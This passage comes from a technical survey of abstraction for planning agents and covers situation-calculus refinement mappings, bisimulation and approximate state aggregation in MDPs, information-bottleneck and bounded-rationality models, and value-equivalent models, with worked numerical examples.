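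The abstraction isn't complete, because the high-level theory leaves open whether the shipment has priority. Under the high-level theory, route B might therefore work, although the low-level theory implies that the shipment is express and can't take that route. This doesn't harm a planner that accepts only plans certain to work. Adding the missing fact about priority and a full list of the routes' connections makes the abstraction complete as well. A complete abstraction that isn't sound can still narrow a search, but the agent must check each plan at the low level.

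Soundness also ensures that every way of carrying out a high-level action has the same effect on the high-level facts. The planner can therefore refine the actions one at a time without backtracking, which is necessary for the figure of 189 candidates to be correct.

A high-level plan can certainly work, in the sense of the table, even when the agent has no concrete plan it can follow. Suppose the agent knows that one of two parallel roads is closed, but not which. Every low-level model contains an open road, so the high-level plan certainly works. But no fixed list of roads works in both models. Banihashemi and colleagues guarantee a concrete plan only if the low-level theory leaves nothing undetermined.

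To verify soundness, a designer has to prove three things from the low-level theory. First, the translated initial facts are true. Second, after any sequence of high-level actions, each action's translated precondition is true exactly when its program can run. Third, after any such sequence, each action's translated effects match what its program does. The second proof would fail in the shipment example if the designer defined Priority as bad weather alone. Because the weather is good, the shipment wouldn't count as priority, and the translated precondition for route B would be true when the agent reaches L2. But the program for route B can't run there, because the shipment is express.

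The third proof can fail if a program allows too much choice. Suppose the delivery robot may carry out "deliver" either by handing over the parcel or by leaving it on the desk, and the high-level theory includes the fact "the recipient has the parcel". That fact becomes true only if the robot hands the parcel over. For such cases, Banihashemi and colleagues suggest using coarser facts or splitting the action. The designer could drop the fact about the recipient, or have separate actions for handing over the parcel and leaving it.

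The mapping can also be used in reverse, to describe in high-level terms what an agent has done. If the agent has taken a road to L1 and another to L2, it has taken route A. A unique description requires, among other conditions, that the same sequence of low-level actions never carries out two different high-level actions. If pushing a box through a door could count either as delivering it or as clearing the corridor, the robot's movements alone wouldn't determine which it had done.

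### When the environment can react

The agent in the logistics example controls everything that happens. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2023) extends the framework to actions whose outcomes depend on the environment. In its example, a driver wants to get from location 11 to location 13, and any drive may end with a flat tyre. The short route goes through location 12, which has no spare, so it works only if the tyre doesn't go flat on the first leg. This is a weak plan, one that succeeds if the environment produces the right outcomes.

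A strong plan succeeds whatever happens. The driver can go through 21, 31 and 22, all of which have spares, and then on to 13, where a flat no longer matters. (The strategy as published allows her to drive only to places with a spare. Taken literally, that would leave her waiting at 22, because 13 has none, so it needs an exception for the destination.)

The high-level theory combines driving and repair into one action, "drive and try to fix", with three possible outcomes: no flat, a flat the driver has repaired, and a flat she can't repair. The mapping now needs two programs for each action: one specifies what the agent does, and the other determines which high-level outcome has occurred.

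When two models are bisimilar, weak plans carry over from the high-level model to the low-level one much as before. Strong plans also carry over if the agent can always complete each high-level action, even if it can't control the outcome. Bisimulation doesn't guarantee this, because it requires only that some run of each action's program finishes. For example, suppose the program for "enter the office" makes the robot wait at a locked door until someone opens it. Some runs end with the robot inside, but in others it waits forever. With the extra condition, the result also covers tasks with several stages, such as driving to 31 and then to 13.

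Hofmann and Belle have since extended the framework to agents with degrees of belief. They require every high-level statement to have exactly the same probability at both levels, which Banihashemi and colleagues think may be too strict for some applications.

### Goals about the whole route

Some goals concern more than the final state, such as "deliver the parcel and never enter the stairwell". Temporal logic expresses these with operators such as "always" and "eventually". In model checking, where engineers verify such formulas automatically, a common kind of abstraction allows every move the real system can make, and usually some it can't. If no path in the abstract model enters the stairwell, no real path does either. But an abstract path to the office doesn't prove that the robot can reach it, because the path might use a move the real system can't make.

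An abstract path into the stairwell may also be a false alarm, meaning that the detailed system can't follow it. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement checks for this. When it finds a false alarm, it splits the block of states that made the path seem possible and tries again. The first blocks come partly from the conditions in the formula being verified, so the engineer has to state the goal in terms of the detailed system before there is an abstraction.

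Continuous systems, such as a robot moving through space, rarely have an exact finite bisimulation. Antoine Girard and George Pappas (2007) developed an approximate version. It requires the observations of matched states to differ by at most a distance δ, and each move in one system to have a counterpart in the other that keeps the difference within δ. A designer can then plan for a temporal-logic goal on a finite model, provided she makes the goal stricter by δ.

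Suppose δ is 10 centimetres and the office lies between 5 and 8 metres along a line. In the finite model, the robot must reach a point between 5.1 and 7.9 metres and stay at least 10 centimetres from the stairwell. The real robot is never more than 10 centimetres from its counterpart in the model, so it reaches the office and avoids the stairwell. But the margin can rule out achievable goals. A target less than 20 centimetres wide leaves no goal region in the finite model, even if the real robot could reach it.

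### Who supplies the mapping

These results show that a goal that refers only to high-level facts can still guide an agent that acts at the low level, as long as someone supplies a sound mapping between the two levels. The designer supplies it in the situation-calculus framework, and in the control example an engineer has to mark which stretch of the line is the office.

Soundness doesn't show that the designer has chosen the right meaning. Suppose she removes the signature from both definitions, so that "deliver" means only unloading and "delivered" means only unloaded. The abstraction is still sound because the two levels still match, and every plan for Delivered can still be refined into a low-level plan, but the client who wanted a signature won't get one. Soundness also doesn't protect against errors in the low-level theory. If the theory treats a road as open after it has closed, the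 guarantee no longer applies to the real journey.

Luo and colleagues automatically compute a sound and complete high-level theory from a low-level theory and a mapping. This works when the theory is propositional and the high-level facts alone determine when each high-level action is possible and what it does. The designer still has to supply the mapping, which defines every high-level term.

Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, tested whether a language model could propose the high-level terms itself. They gave GPT-4o, released in 2024, a detailed planning problem and a purpose in plain English, such as to abstract over different kinds of transport and accommodation, and asked it to write an abstract version of the problem. They ran each of 35 new benchmarks five times, and human experts scored the changes that the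 purpose required. The table gives the average score for each kind of task. The prompts included a worked example for every kind except removing parameters.

| Task | Benchmarks | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a parameter, such as the view from a hotel room | 10 | 99.7% |
| Merge alternative actions, such as booking a hotel and booking an Airbnb | 8 | 97% |
| Merge a sequence, such as entering a username and then a password | 11 | 80% |
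| Merge alternative sequences, such as the steps for a workshop on campus or online | 6 | 61% |

GPT-4o was better at abstracting actions than facts. When it had to merge sequences, it usually got the actions right but often kept more separate facts than it needed. This is a serious weakness for defining goals, because goals consist of facts. Newer models would probably score higher.

The checks were also weaker than a proof of soundness. A validator looked for syntax errors, a planner tried to solve the abstract problem, and the experts compared the result with a human-written abstraction. Banihashemi and colleagues didn't ask GPT-4o for a refinement mapping, so the planner could show only that the abstract problem had a solution, not that an agent could carry it out. In some runs, GPT-4o merged "order food" and "cook" into an action called "eat". A planner could use that action, but the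 plan would end before anyone had eaten. A mapping would have made the mistake easy to see, because it would have defined "eat" as ordering food or cooking.

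## Grouping states in Markov decision processes, 1997 to 2024

In the logic-based planning frameworks, a designer supplies the mapping between levels, but a program can compute the grouping of states in an MDP because the rewards and transition probabilities determine which states are interchangeable.

Dean and Givan's algorithm starts by putting two states in the same block if each action earns the same reward in both. It then splits any block whose states differ in their probability of moving to some block, so that the states in each part have the same probability. When no such blocks remain, the partition is a bisimulation. Dean and Givan prove that this is the coarsest bisimulation that groups only states with the same rewards, and that an optimal policy for the smaller MDP is also optimal for the original.

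This coarsest grouping may still be no smaller than the original. Suppose the delivery robot's floor has cells 1 to 4 in the corridor and 5 to 8 in the office, and "forward" and "back" each move the robot by one cell. The robot earns a reward for every step that starts in the office. The algorithm begins with two blocks, corridor and office. Cell 4 is the only corridor cell that leads straight into the office, so the algorithm splits it off. Cell 3 is then the only remaining corridor cell that leads to cell 4, so the algorithm splits it off too, and so on down the corridor. "Back" has the same effect in the office, starting with cell 5. The algorithm ends with eight blocks, one for each cell.

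Exact grouping helps when a feature has no effect. If each state also recorded the colour of the carpet, the algorithm would discard the colour. But the probabilities are usually estimates, and as Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004) point out in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a tiny error can separate two states that would otherwise share a block.

### Five groupings, from fine to coarse

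An agent that only needs to act well can group states under a weaker condition than bisimulation. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts earlier proposals into five types by what the states in a block must have in common. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same researchers, summarises the results.

Some of the types depend on Q*(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Q-learning estimates these values from experience. After each step, the agent moves its estimate for the last state and action towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action. When states are grouped, the agent keeps one estimate for each block and action.

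| Grouping | What states in a block share | Does planning on the blocks find an optimal policy? | Does Q-learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ_model | Rewards and probabilities of moving to each block | Yes | Yes |
| φ_Qπ | The value of each action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| φ_Q* | The value of each action if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Yes | Yes |
| φ_a* | The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though the estimates may never settle |
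| φ_π* | The best action | Not always | Not always |

Suppose one state gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the task, while another gives no reward but leads to a third state that gives a reward of 1 and ends it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first two states are both worth 0.9 whatever the agent does. φ_Qπ can therefore merge them, but φ_model can't, because their rewards and next states differ. φ_Q* can also merge states whose differences would matter only to an agent that made mistakes later.

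Walsh and colleagues illustrate the coarser types with a grid world in which each state records a position, a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour, and another changes the counter, with a fixed penalty. Neither action helps the agent reach its goal. φ_Q* drops the counter but keeps the colour, because the colour affects the penalty for changing it. φ_a* drops both. If the colour and the counter can each take 100 values, the full model has 10,000 states for each position, φ_Q* has 100 and φ_a* has one.

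Q-learning's estimates may never converge under φ_a* because the estimate for changing the colour depends on which colours the agent has met recently. This does no harm, since the best action still has the highest estimate. The estimates do converge if the agent follows a fixed rule for choosing actions while it learns.

### When the same best action isn't enough

In the same grid world, φ_π* keeps only one of the two coordinates, and planning with that coordinate alone gives a bad policy. A three-state example shows why.

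A robot at a junction can go left into corridor A for no reward, or right into corridor B for a reward of 1. In both corridors, going right delivers the parcel and ends the errand, for a reward of 10 in A and 2 in B. Going left in either corridor ends the errand for no reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, going left at the junction is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and going right is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8.

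Since "right" is the best action in both corridors, φ_π* merges them. In the merged model, delivery earns some average r between 2 and 10. Going left at the junction appears to be worth 0.9r and going right 1 + 0.9r, so the robot goes right whatever the value of r, and loses 6.2. Q-learning leads to the same mistake. The blocks can still represent the best policy, which is to go left at the junction and right in the merged corridor. Walsh and colleagues note that policy search may therefore still work, since it can compare whole policies by the rewards they actually earn.

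The three coarsest groupings depend on the optimal policy or its values, so the agent has to solve the problem before it can simplify it. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, object that this often defeats the purpose of grouping states.

Walsh and colleagues reuse work across related problems. Their algorithm solves a sample of these problems, records which features mattered in any of them, and drops the others from new problems. This could help a robot that runs similar errands all year. But if the sample is small, the algorithm may drop a feature that didn't matter in those problems but does matter in a later one.

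### States that are nearly equivalent

Relaxing exact equality is the other way to get smaller models. *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (1997), by Dean, Givan and Sonia Leach, lets the states in a block differ slightly and gives the smaller model a range for each probability instead of a single number. For the corridor with the sticking door, the model gives "go" a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 of reaching the office. If arriving earns 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, repeating "go" is worth between 9.37 and 9.76, so the robot can safely prefer it to any alternative worth less than 9.37.

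Ferns and colleagues measure how far apart two states are. With rewards between 0 and 1, their distance satisfies

d(s, t) = max over actions of [(1 − γ) × difference in reward + γ × K(next states of s, next states of t)].

K is the Kantorovich distance between two probability distributions. To calculate it, consider every way of turning one distribution into the other by moving probability between states. For each way, multiply the amount moved from u to v by d(u, v) and add up the results. K is the smallest such total. Because d is defined in terms of itself, a program starts with all distances at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until they converge. Bisimilar states have distance zero, and the optimal values of two states differ by at most their distance divided by 1 − γ.

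For example, suppose the agent earns nothing in states s and t. It moves to v with probability 0.50 from s and 0.51 from t, and otherwise moves to u. It then stays where it is forever, earning 1 per step in v and nothing in u. With γ = 0.9, the distance between u and v is 1, and the distance between s and t is 0.9 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.009. The values of s and t therefore differ by at most 0.09, and the actual difference is exactly 0.09. Bisimulation would keep s and t separate, but an agent that tolerates distances up to 0.01 can merge them.

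The distances take a lot of computation. A thousand states form 499,500 pairs, and reaching an accuracy of 0.01 takes 44 rounds, so there are about 22 million transport problems to solve for each action. A follow-up paper, *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2006), contrasts the work of solving one such problem with that of finding the optimal values directly, which takes a single linear program with one variable per state. An agent with only one task would therefore usually do better to solve the original MDP.

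### How much a near match can cost

Abel and colleagues asked how much reward an agent can lose by planning on approximate blocks. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the Q* values of states in the same block differ by at most ε for every action. They prove that the best policy for the blocks loses at most

2ε/(1 − γ)²

when the agent follows it in the original MDP.

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, each value in the grouped model can be wrong by up to ε/(1 − γ) = 0.1. The agent may therefore overrate one action by 0.1, underrate a better one by 0.1, and lose 0.2 by choosing the wrong one. If it makes a mistake of this size at every step, its total discounted loss is 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. No policy can achieve a discounted reward above 1/(1 − γ) = 10, so a difference of 0.01 between states could reduce the agent's reward by a fifth of the maximum. With γ = 0.99, the bound on the loss is 200 but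 the maximum reward is only 100, so the bound guarantees nothing.

This is a worst case, and an agent that rarely faces close decisions should lose far less. Abel and colleagues also give bounds for three other groupings, including one that groups states with similar rewards and transitions. At ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, all three bounds exceed 10 and so guarantee nothing.

The bound for similar rewards and transitions grows with the number of states, because many small differences in probability can add up. Suppose one state leads at random to any of 100 rooms that contain rewards, and another to any of 100 empty rooms. If each room has its own block, the probability of reaching any particular room differs by only 0.01 between the two states. A test that compares these probabilities one at a time with a tolerance of 0.01 would merge the two states, even though one leads only to rooms with rewards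 and the other only to empty rooms.

Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, use a similar construction to show that this kind of test can cause very large losses however small the tolerance. They recommend summing the differences instead, which gives 2 in this example, the largest possible total. For rewards between 0 and 1, if this sum and the difference in reward between a state and its block are both at most ε, the loss is again at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², regardless of the number of states.

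### Finding the smallest grouping

Even-Dar and Mansour prove that finding the fewest blocks that meet an agent's chosen tolerance is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the number of states. Exact minimisation, where the tolerance is zero, takes polynomial time if the states are listed explicitly.

The difference arises because near equality, unlike equality, isn't transitive. Suppose three states have rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and the tolerance is 0.01. The middle state can share a block with either of the others, but all three can't share one. There is no longer a unique coarsest grouping, and each choice can affect later ones. Even-Dar and Mansour's proof turns each point in space into a state, with one action per coordinate and that coordinate's value as the action's reward. Finding the fewest blocks then amounts to finding the fewest tight clusters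 of points, a problem already known to be hard.

They also offer a fast approximate algorithm, but its guarantee is weak. For an MDP with 10,000 states, it returns either the original MDP unchanged or a grouping that has no more blocks than the minimum but whose error may be up to 100 times the tolerance.

Dean and Givan prove that even finding the coarsest exact grouping becomes NP-hard when logical formulas describe the blocks compactly. A bounded agent therefore can't count on finding the best abstraction, but it can settle for one that is good enough.

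### How much detail the data can support

So far the agent has known the true probabilities. If it has to estimate them, a wrong grouping can still give better estimates. Suppose the robot tries "go" equally often from each of the four corridor cells, where the true chances of success are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6. It can estimate each cell's chance separately, or pool its trials into one estimate for the whole corridor. The table gives the typical (root mean square) error.

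| Total trials | Cells 1 to 3, separate | Cells 1 to 3, pooled | Cell 4, separate | Cell 4, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 400 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

After 20 trials, pooling is better for every cell, even the one with the sticking door, because five trials per cell are too few for accurate separate estimates. After 400 trials, separate estimates are better for every cell. The pooled estimate has an approximation error that more data doesn't remove, while the separate estimates have a larger estimation error that shrinks with more data.

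Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose a statistical test for choosing between candidate abstractions on this basis. Their guarantee holds for a finite amount of data, but it requires assumptions about the candidates, so someone still has to propose sensible ones. The trade-off also suggests that a learning agent should start with coarse blocks and split them as evidence comes in, rather than commit to one level of detail.

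### Blocks that don't predict the next block

Marcus Hutter's work on extreme state aggregation does not require the grouped process to be Markov. The agent groups situations by their Q* values, even if the current block and action don't determine the probabilities of the next block. Abel and colleagues point out that Hutter's bound on the loss is the same as theirs, although his setting is more general and the original process needn't be an MDP either.

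The earlier pair of states, one that gives a reward of 0.9 now and one that leads to a reward of 1 on the next step, shows how this can work. If the two are merged and the agent is equally likely to be in either, the merged model predicts an average reward of 0.45 now and a 50% chance of a reward of 1 next, for a total value of 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.9. This value is correct, as it would be for any other mixture. But the model predicts the next step poorly, because what happens next depends on which of the two states the agent is in.

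Grouping states with similar Q* values can greatly reduce the number an agent has to handle. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, every Q* value lies between 0 and 10. Dividing that range into steps of 0.01 gives 1,000 steps per action, so an agent with two actions needs at most a million blocks, however many states its environment has. This limit rises steeply with the number of actions, reaching 10³⁰ for ten. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) extends the approach to mappings that also match different actions, such as turning left in one room and turning right in its mirror image.

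These blocks are poorly suited to stating goals. Cells in different rooms share a block if their actions have the same values, and cells in the office may be split between blocks, so the model may contain nothing that corresponds to a room.

### Actions that last many steps

The eight-cell floor was hard to group partly because the robot moved one cell at a time. In 1999, Richard Sutton and colleagues introduced options, which are actions that can last for many steps. An option consists of a set of states in which it can start, a policy to follow, and a probability of stopping in each state. "Go to the office" might start in any corridor cell, move forward at each step, and stop in cell 5. All four corridor cells then lead to the same place, although the trip takes one to four steps.

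Options also overcome a limitation of groupings that preserve the best action. The best movement for a robot leaving a room depends on which side of the door it is on, but the option "leave by the door" may be the best choice throughout the room.

Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues (2020), in *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions*, define options relative to a grouping of states, so that each option starts in one block and ends when the agent leaves it. They identify combinations of groupings and options that can still represent a near-optimal policy. This does not guarantee that an agent will find such a policy when it plans, as the junction example showed.

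Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris (2024), in *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options*, take a set of options as given and keep only the information the agent needs to predict their results. An abstraction φ keeps enough information if φ(s) determines whether each option can start in state s and gives the same probabilities as s does for the detailed state in which the option will end. They prove that trajectories simulated in the abstract model have the same distribution as real ones if and only if φ meets this condition.

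The corridor needs only one abstract state for "go to the office", because the option always ends in cell 5. If arriving earns 10 and γ is 0.9, the option is worth 10 from cell 4, 9 from cell 3, 8.1 from cell 2 and 7.29 from cell 1. The abstract model gives the average, which is about 8.60 if all four cells are equally likely and doesn't match the value from any one of them. A robot that must choose between the office and a nearby charger may therefore need to know more about its position than that it is in the corridor.

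Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris train a neural network to find φ by maximising the mutual information between what φ keeps and what the options do. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to navigate a maze. Its state was 29 numbers, and its eight options each moved it a fixed distance in one direction. The network kept mainly the robot's position and body orientation, and discarded most of the detail about its joints. Averaged over nine goals, an agent that planned with this model learned faster than DreamerV2 and DreamerV3, two well-known systems from 2021 and 2023 that also learn models of their environments.

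The accompanying theorem bounds the error in the value of any policy if the model's predictions are accurate in every state. Training controls only the average error over the states in the data, so the agent could still make serious mistakes in a state it has rarely visited.

### The reward comes first

Dean and Givan's algorithm begins by separating states with different rewards, and the coarser groupings use Q* values, which also depend on the reward. All of these methods therefore choose an abstraction to suit a goal already defined on the detailed states. A new goal can make the old blocks useless. If the agent in the grid world began to earn a reward for making things blue, φ_a* would have to include colour, which it had previously dropped.

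Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris partly avoid this, because their φ depends only on what the options do and can serve many goals. But they still define each goal as a set of detailed states and then map it into the abstract model, where every abstract state that contains a goal state counts as success. Suppose someone wants the four-legged robot to stand at the exit with its front left leg raised. If φ records only position and orientation, the abstract goal is to stand at the exit facing the right way, and the robot can meet it with all four feet on the floor.

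Dean and Givan's algorithm accepts any initial partition, so a designer can start with coarse terms, such as one block for each room. The algorithm then splits the blocks until all states in a block have the same probabilities of moving to each block under a given action. The robot can then plan exactly for any reward that depends only on which room it is in. As the eight-cell floor shows, this may save little. The designer must also decide which cells make up the office before the algorithm can start.

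## Choosing detail by its cost and its use, 1999 to 2025

Algorithms that group the states of an MDP look for blocks that meet a given error tolerance. They don't account for the resources an agent uses to distinguish two states. Other researchers start from those resources. They add a penalty for information, and the size of the penalty determines which distinctions the agent should keep. But finding the best abstraction for a given penalty can take more computation than the abstraction saves.

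### Bits about what?

Engineers who compress signals face a similar choice. In rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, the engineer picks a distortion function that measures how bad it is to store one thing in place of another. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the fewest bits the stored version can carry about the original while keeping the average distortion at or below D.

The theory gives no help in picking the distortion function, although this determines which features of the signal survive. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, use speech as an example. A transcript takes far fewer bits than a recording and keeps every word, but it is little use to someone who wants to identify the speaker. They therefore replaced the distortion function with a second variable, Y, which the record should help to predict. If X is the original and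 B is the record of it, the best record minimises

I(B;X) − β I(B;Y).

The first term is the size of the record, and the second is how much information it contains about Y. β sets how many extra bits of memory are acceptable for one more bit of information about Y. At β = 0, the best record puts everything in one block, and as β grows, the record becomes more detailed.

In the best record, the probability of putting x in block b is proportional to p(b) exp(−β D), where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predictions about Y that x and b support. States that support the same predictions therefore end up in the same block. Tishby and colleagues derived this measure of error from the objective rather than choosing it in advance.

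In the corridor with the sticking door, let X be one of the four cells, each equally likely, and let Y be whether "go" succeeds, which it does with probability 0.8 in cells 1 to 3 and 0.6 in cell 4. Separating cells 1 to 3 is never useful. Recording whether the robot is in cell 4 takes 0.81 bits and gives only 0.027 bits of information about Y. If each cell must belong wholly to one block, a separate block for cell 4 is worthwhile only when β is above about 30.

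To find the best record, a program repeatedly updates, in turn, the assignment of states to blocks, the size of each block and the prediction made from each block. It must already have the joint probabilities of X and Y, so whoever runs it has to know more about the world than the agent will be able to store. The program converges, but *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* notes that the 1999 paper doesn't address how quickly.

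Bits of information about Y also don't measure utility. For example, suppose the world consists of two independent fair bits, and an agent can store only one bit. It earns 10 for guessing the first correctly and 1 for guessing the second.

| What the agent stores | Average reward |
|---|---|
| The first bit | 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 10.5 |
| The second bit | 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 6 |
| Whether the two bits are equal | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 |
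| Nothing | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 |

The first three records each carry one bit of information about the world. If Y is the pair of bits, the information bottleneck ranks these records equally at every β, although the third is no more useful than an empty memory. The designer can make the method rank the first bit higher by choosing that bit as Y, but this requires her to decide beforehand which bit matters.

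In *Implications of Rational Inattention* (2003), the economist Christopher Sims assumed that people can take in only a limited number of bits, and that they choose what to notice so as to make the best decisions they can. He used this to explain why prices and spending respond slowly to news. One can also replace the fixed limit with a penalty for each bit the agent takes in.

A heating controller estimates the outdoor temperature, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, and its loss is the square of its error. The best reading with a given number of bits is the true temperature blurred by normally distributed noise, and each additional bit halves the remaining error. The average loss is 16 with no reading, 4 with one bit, 1 with two and 0.25 with three. If each bit adds a penalty of 2, the controller does best with two bits, for a total of 5. If humidity has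 a standard deviation of only 1, on a scale where errors in the two estimates count equally, the first bit about it would reduce the loss by 0.75 but add a penalty of 2, so the controller should leave humidity out of its model.

### A price on departing from the default

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, apply this cost to choosing an action. Their agent starts with a default policy p₀, its action probabilities before it thinks about the decision, and thinking changes these to p. They assume that the cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on probability, that less probable results cost more, and that the costs of successive steps add up. Only a logarithm meets these conditions, so picking one of eight equally likely actions costs three times as much as picking one of two.

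The agent then maximises expected utility minus a price times the divergence from its default:

Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log [p(x)/p₀(x)].

The penalty for departing from the default p₀ has weight 1/β, and the solution is p(x) = p₀(x) exp(βU(x))/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the default gives all actions equal probability, this is the logit rule from economics, as *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) notes.

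For example, suppose the left door is worth 10, the right door is worth 8, and the default is to pick either with equal probability. With a penalty of 2 per nat of information (the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits), the agent picks the left door 73% of the time. Its average utility is 9.46, and subtracting the information penalty of 0.22 leaves 9.24. Ortega and Braun call this the certainty equivalent, because a guaranteed 9.24 would be just as good for the agent. The agent would always pick the left door and get 10 if there were no penalty, and would keep to its default and get 9 if the penalty were enormous.

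In *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making* (2015), Tim Genewein and colleagues considered an agent that faces many situations and can also choose its default. The best default is the average of its policies across situations. The average divergence from that default is the mutual information between situation and action, so the agent incurs a penalty for each bit by which its behaviour depends on the situation. As the penalty per bit rises, the agent begins to treat different situations alike.

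Suppose a robot has to deliver each parcel to one of four offices, two in the east wing and two in the west, and each is equally likely to be the right one. Delivering to the right office is worth 10. Delivering to the other office in the same wing is worth 9, because somebody there will pass the parcel on, and delivering to the wrong wing is worth 0.

| Price per nat | Right office | Other office in the right wing | Wrong wing | Bits used |
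|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 1.94 |
| 2 | 61.7% | 37.4% | 0.8% | 0.97 |
| 20 | 31.6% | 30.1% | 38.3% | 0.04 |

When the penalty on information is lowest, the robot distinguishes all four offices. At the middle penalty it uses about one bit, nearly all of it to choose the wing. The payoffs make wings a useful category, so nobody had to tell the robot to use them. At the highest penalty it barely uses the label.

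Genewein and colleagues also obtained hierarchies by dividing a decision into stages, each with its own price on information. The robot could choose a wing first, then an office. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) connects such stages by setting the utility of an early choice to the certainty equivalent of the choices that follow it. At a price of 2, the right wing is worth 9.56 rather than 10, because the robot still has to use information to find the right office or risk picking the wrong one.

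Producing the table requires comparing the payoffs of every office for every parcel, which means 16 payoffs for four offices but a million for a thousand offices. The model counts only the information in the robot's final policy, not the work of making these comparisons. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges this gap in a similar model, noting that having a target for optimisation doesn't show how difficult it is to reach.

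One of their simulations seems to illustrate the problem. An agent chooses among three actions with expected rewards of −1, 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. It imagines several possible environments, and an algorithm adjusts its policy over a number of rounds to balance reward against a penalty for using information about which environment is real. When the penalty is low, the agent varies its action with the imagined environment. At moderate penalties it settles on the third action. At penalties above about 10 its choices become increasingly random, until it chooses all three actions equally often.

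Random choice can't be the best policy when the penalty on information is high. Always taking the third action also requires no information about the environment, and it earns 1 on average instead of 0. The agent probably chooses randomly because the algorithm starts with equal probabilities and stops too soon. At a penalty of 10,000, each round multiplies the odds of the third action against the second by about 1.0001, so 10,000 rounds would raise them from 1 to only 2.7. The model's penalty doesn't cover the rounds the algorithm would need to finish.

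### Models with the same values

Some errors in a model do no harm. Grimm and colleagues made this precise with the Bellman update, the basic step in calculating values. Given a policy and a function V that assigns each state a value, the Bellman update for a state is the expected immediate reward under that policy plus the expected V of the next state, discounted if the problem has a discount factor. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they produce the same update in every state for every policy and function in those sets.

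In the eight-cell building, "go" leads from cell 1 to cell 5 with probability 0.5 and to cell 6 with probability 0.3. A simpler model might assign probability 0.8 to cell 5 and zero to cell 6. This error does not change the updates if every function in the set gives the two cells the same value. If someone puts a charger in cell 6 and adds a function that gives that cell a higher value than cell 5, the models are no longer equivalent.

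More models qualify when the sets are smaller. Grimm and colleagues proved that only the true model qualifies if the sets contain all policies and all functions. With finitely many states, this follows from considering two kinds of V. If V is zero everywhere, the update for a policy that takes a particular action is the reward for that action. If V is 1 in one state and zero elsewhere, the update also includes the probability of reaching that state. A model that matches the true updates in all these cases must therefore have the true rewards and probabilities.

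Value equivalence therefore saves memory only after someone has ruled out some policies or functions. It also doesn't help an agent check a candidate model, since a direct comparison requires the real environment's updates.

In a 2021 follow-up, Grimm and colleagues dropped the separate set of functions. They called a model proper value equivalent if each policy in a given set has the same long-run value in the model as in the real environment. Arumugam and Van Roy explain that this matters for planning because, if a model gets the values of all deterministic policies right, its best policy is also best in the real environment, even if many of its detailed predictions are wrong. They also report that MuZero, a game-playing program, learns by minimising an error of this kind.

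### Compressing the environment

Even a value-equivalent model may be too large for a bounded agent. In *Deciding What to Model*, Arumugam and Van Roy therefore allow approximate equivalence, and apply rate-distortion theory to whole environments. Their agent doesn't know which of many possible MDPs it is in. It acts for K episodes of H steps each, with rewards between 0 and 1, and the thing it has to compress is the identity of the true MDP, M. The rate-distortion function is

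R(D) = the minimum of I(M; M̃) over simplified models M̃ with E[d(M, M̃)] ≤ D.

The distortion d(M, M̃) is the square of the largest difference between the two models' Bellman updates, over all states and all the policies and functions under consideration.

This measure handles the two-bit world correctly. With the payoffs scaled down to 1 and 0.1, each bit determines whether a particular action earns its payoff or nothing. A model that records the first bit and always assigns 0.05 to the second action is wrong by at most 0.05, so its distortion is 0.0025. A model that records the second bit and always assigns 0.5 to the first action has a distortion of 0.25. An agent with room for one bit should therefore record the first. An agent needs both bits only if it can tolerate no error.

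The agent learns by value-equivalent sampling for reinforcement learning (VSRL), which repeats the same steps in each episode:

1. From its current beliefs about the environment, compute the compression that achieves R(D). This gives the probability of each simplified model for each possible true environment.
2. Draw one complete environment at random according to those beliefs.
3. Use the compression to draw a simplified model of that environment.
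4. Find the best policy for the simplified model.
5. Follow that policy for one episode and record what happens.
6. Update the beliefs.

Without steps 1 and 3, this procedure is posterior sampling, the standard method for learning the whole environment. The compression changes between episodes because what is worth recording depends on what the agent already believes.

Regret is the total reward that the agent loses over the K episodes compared with the best possible policy. For VSRL, Arumugam and Van Roy prove that

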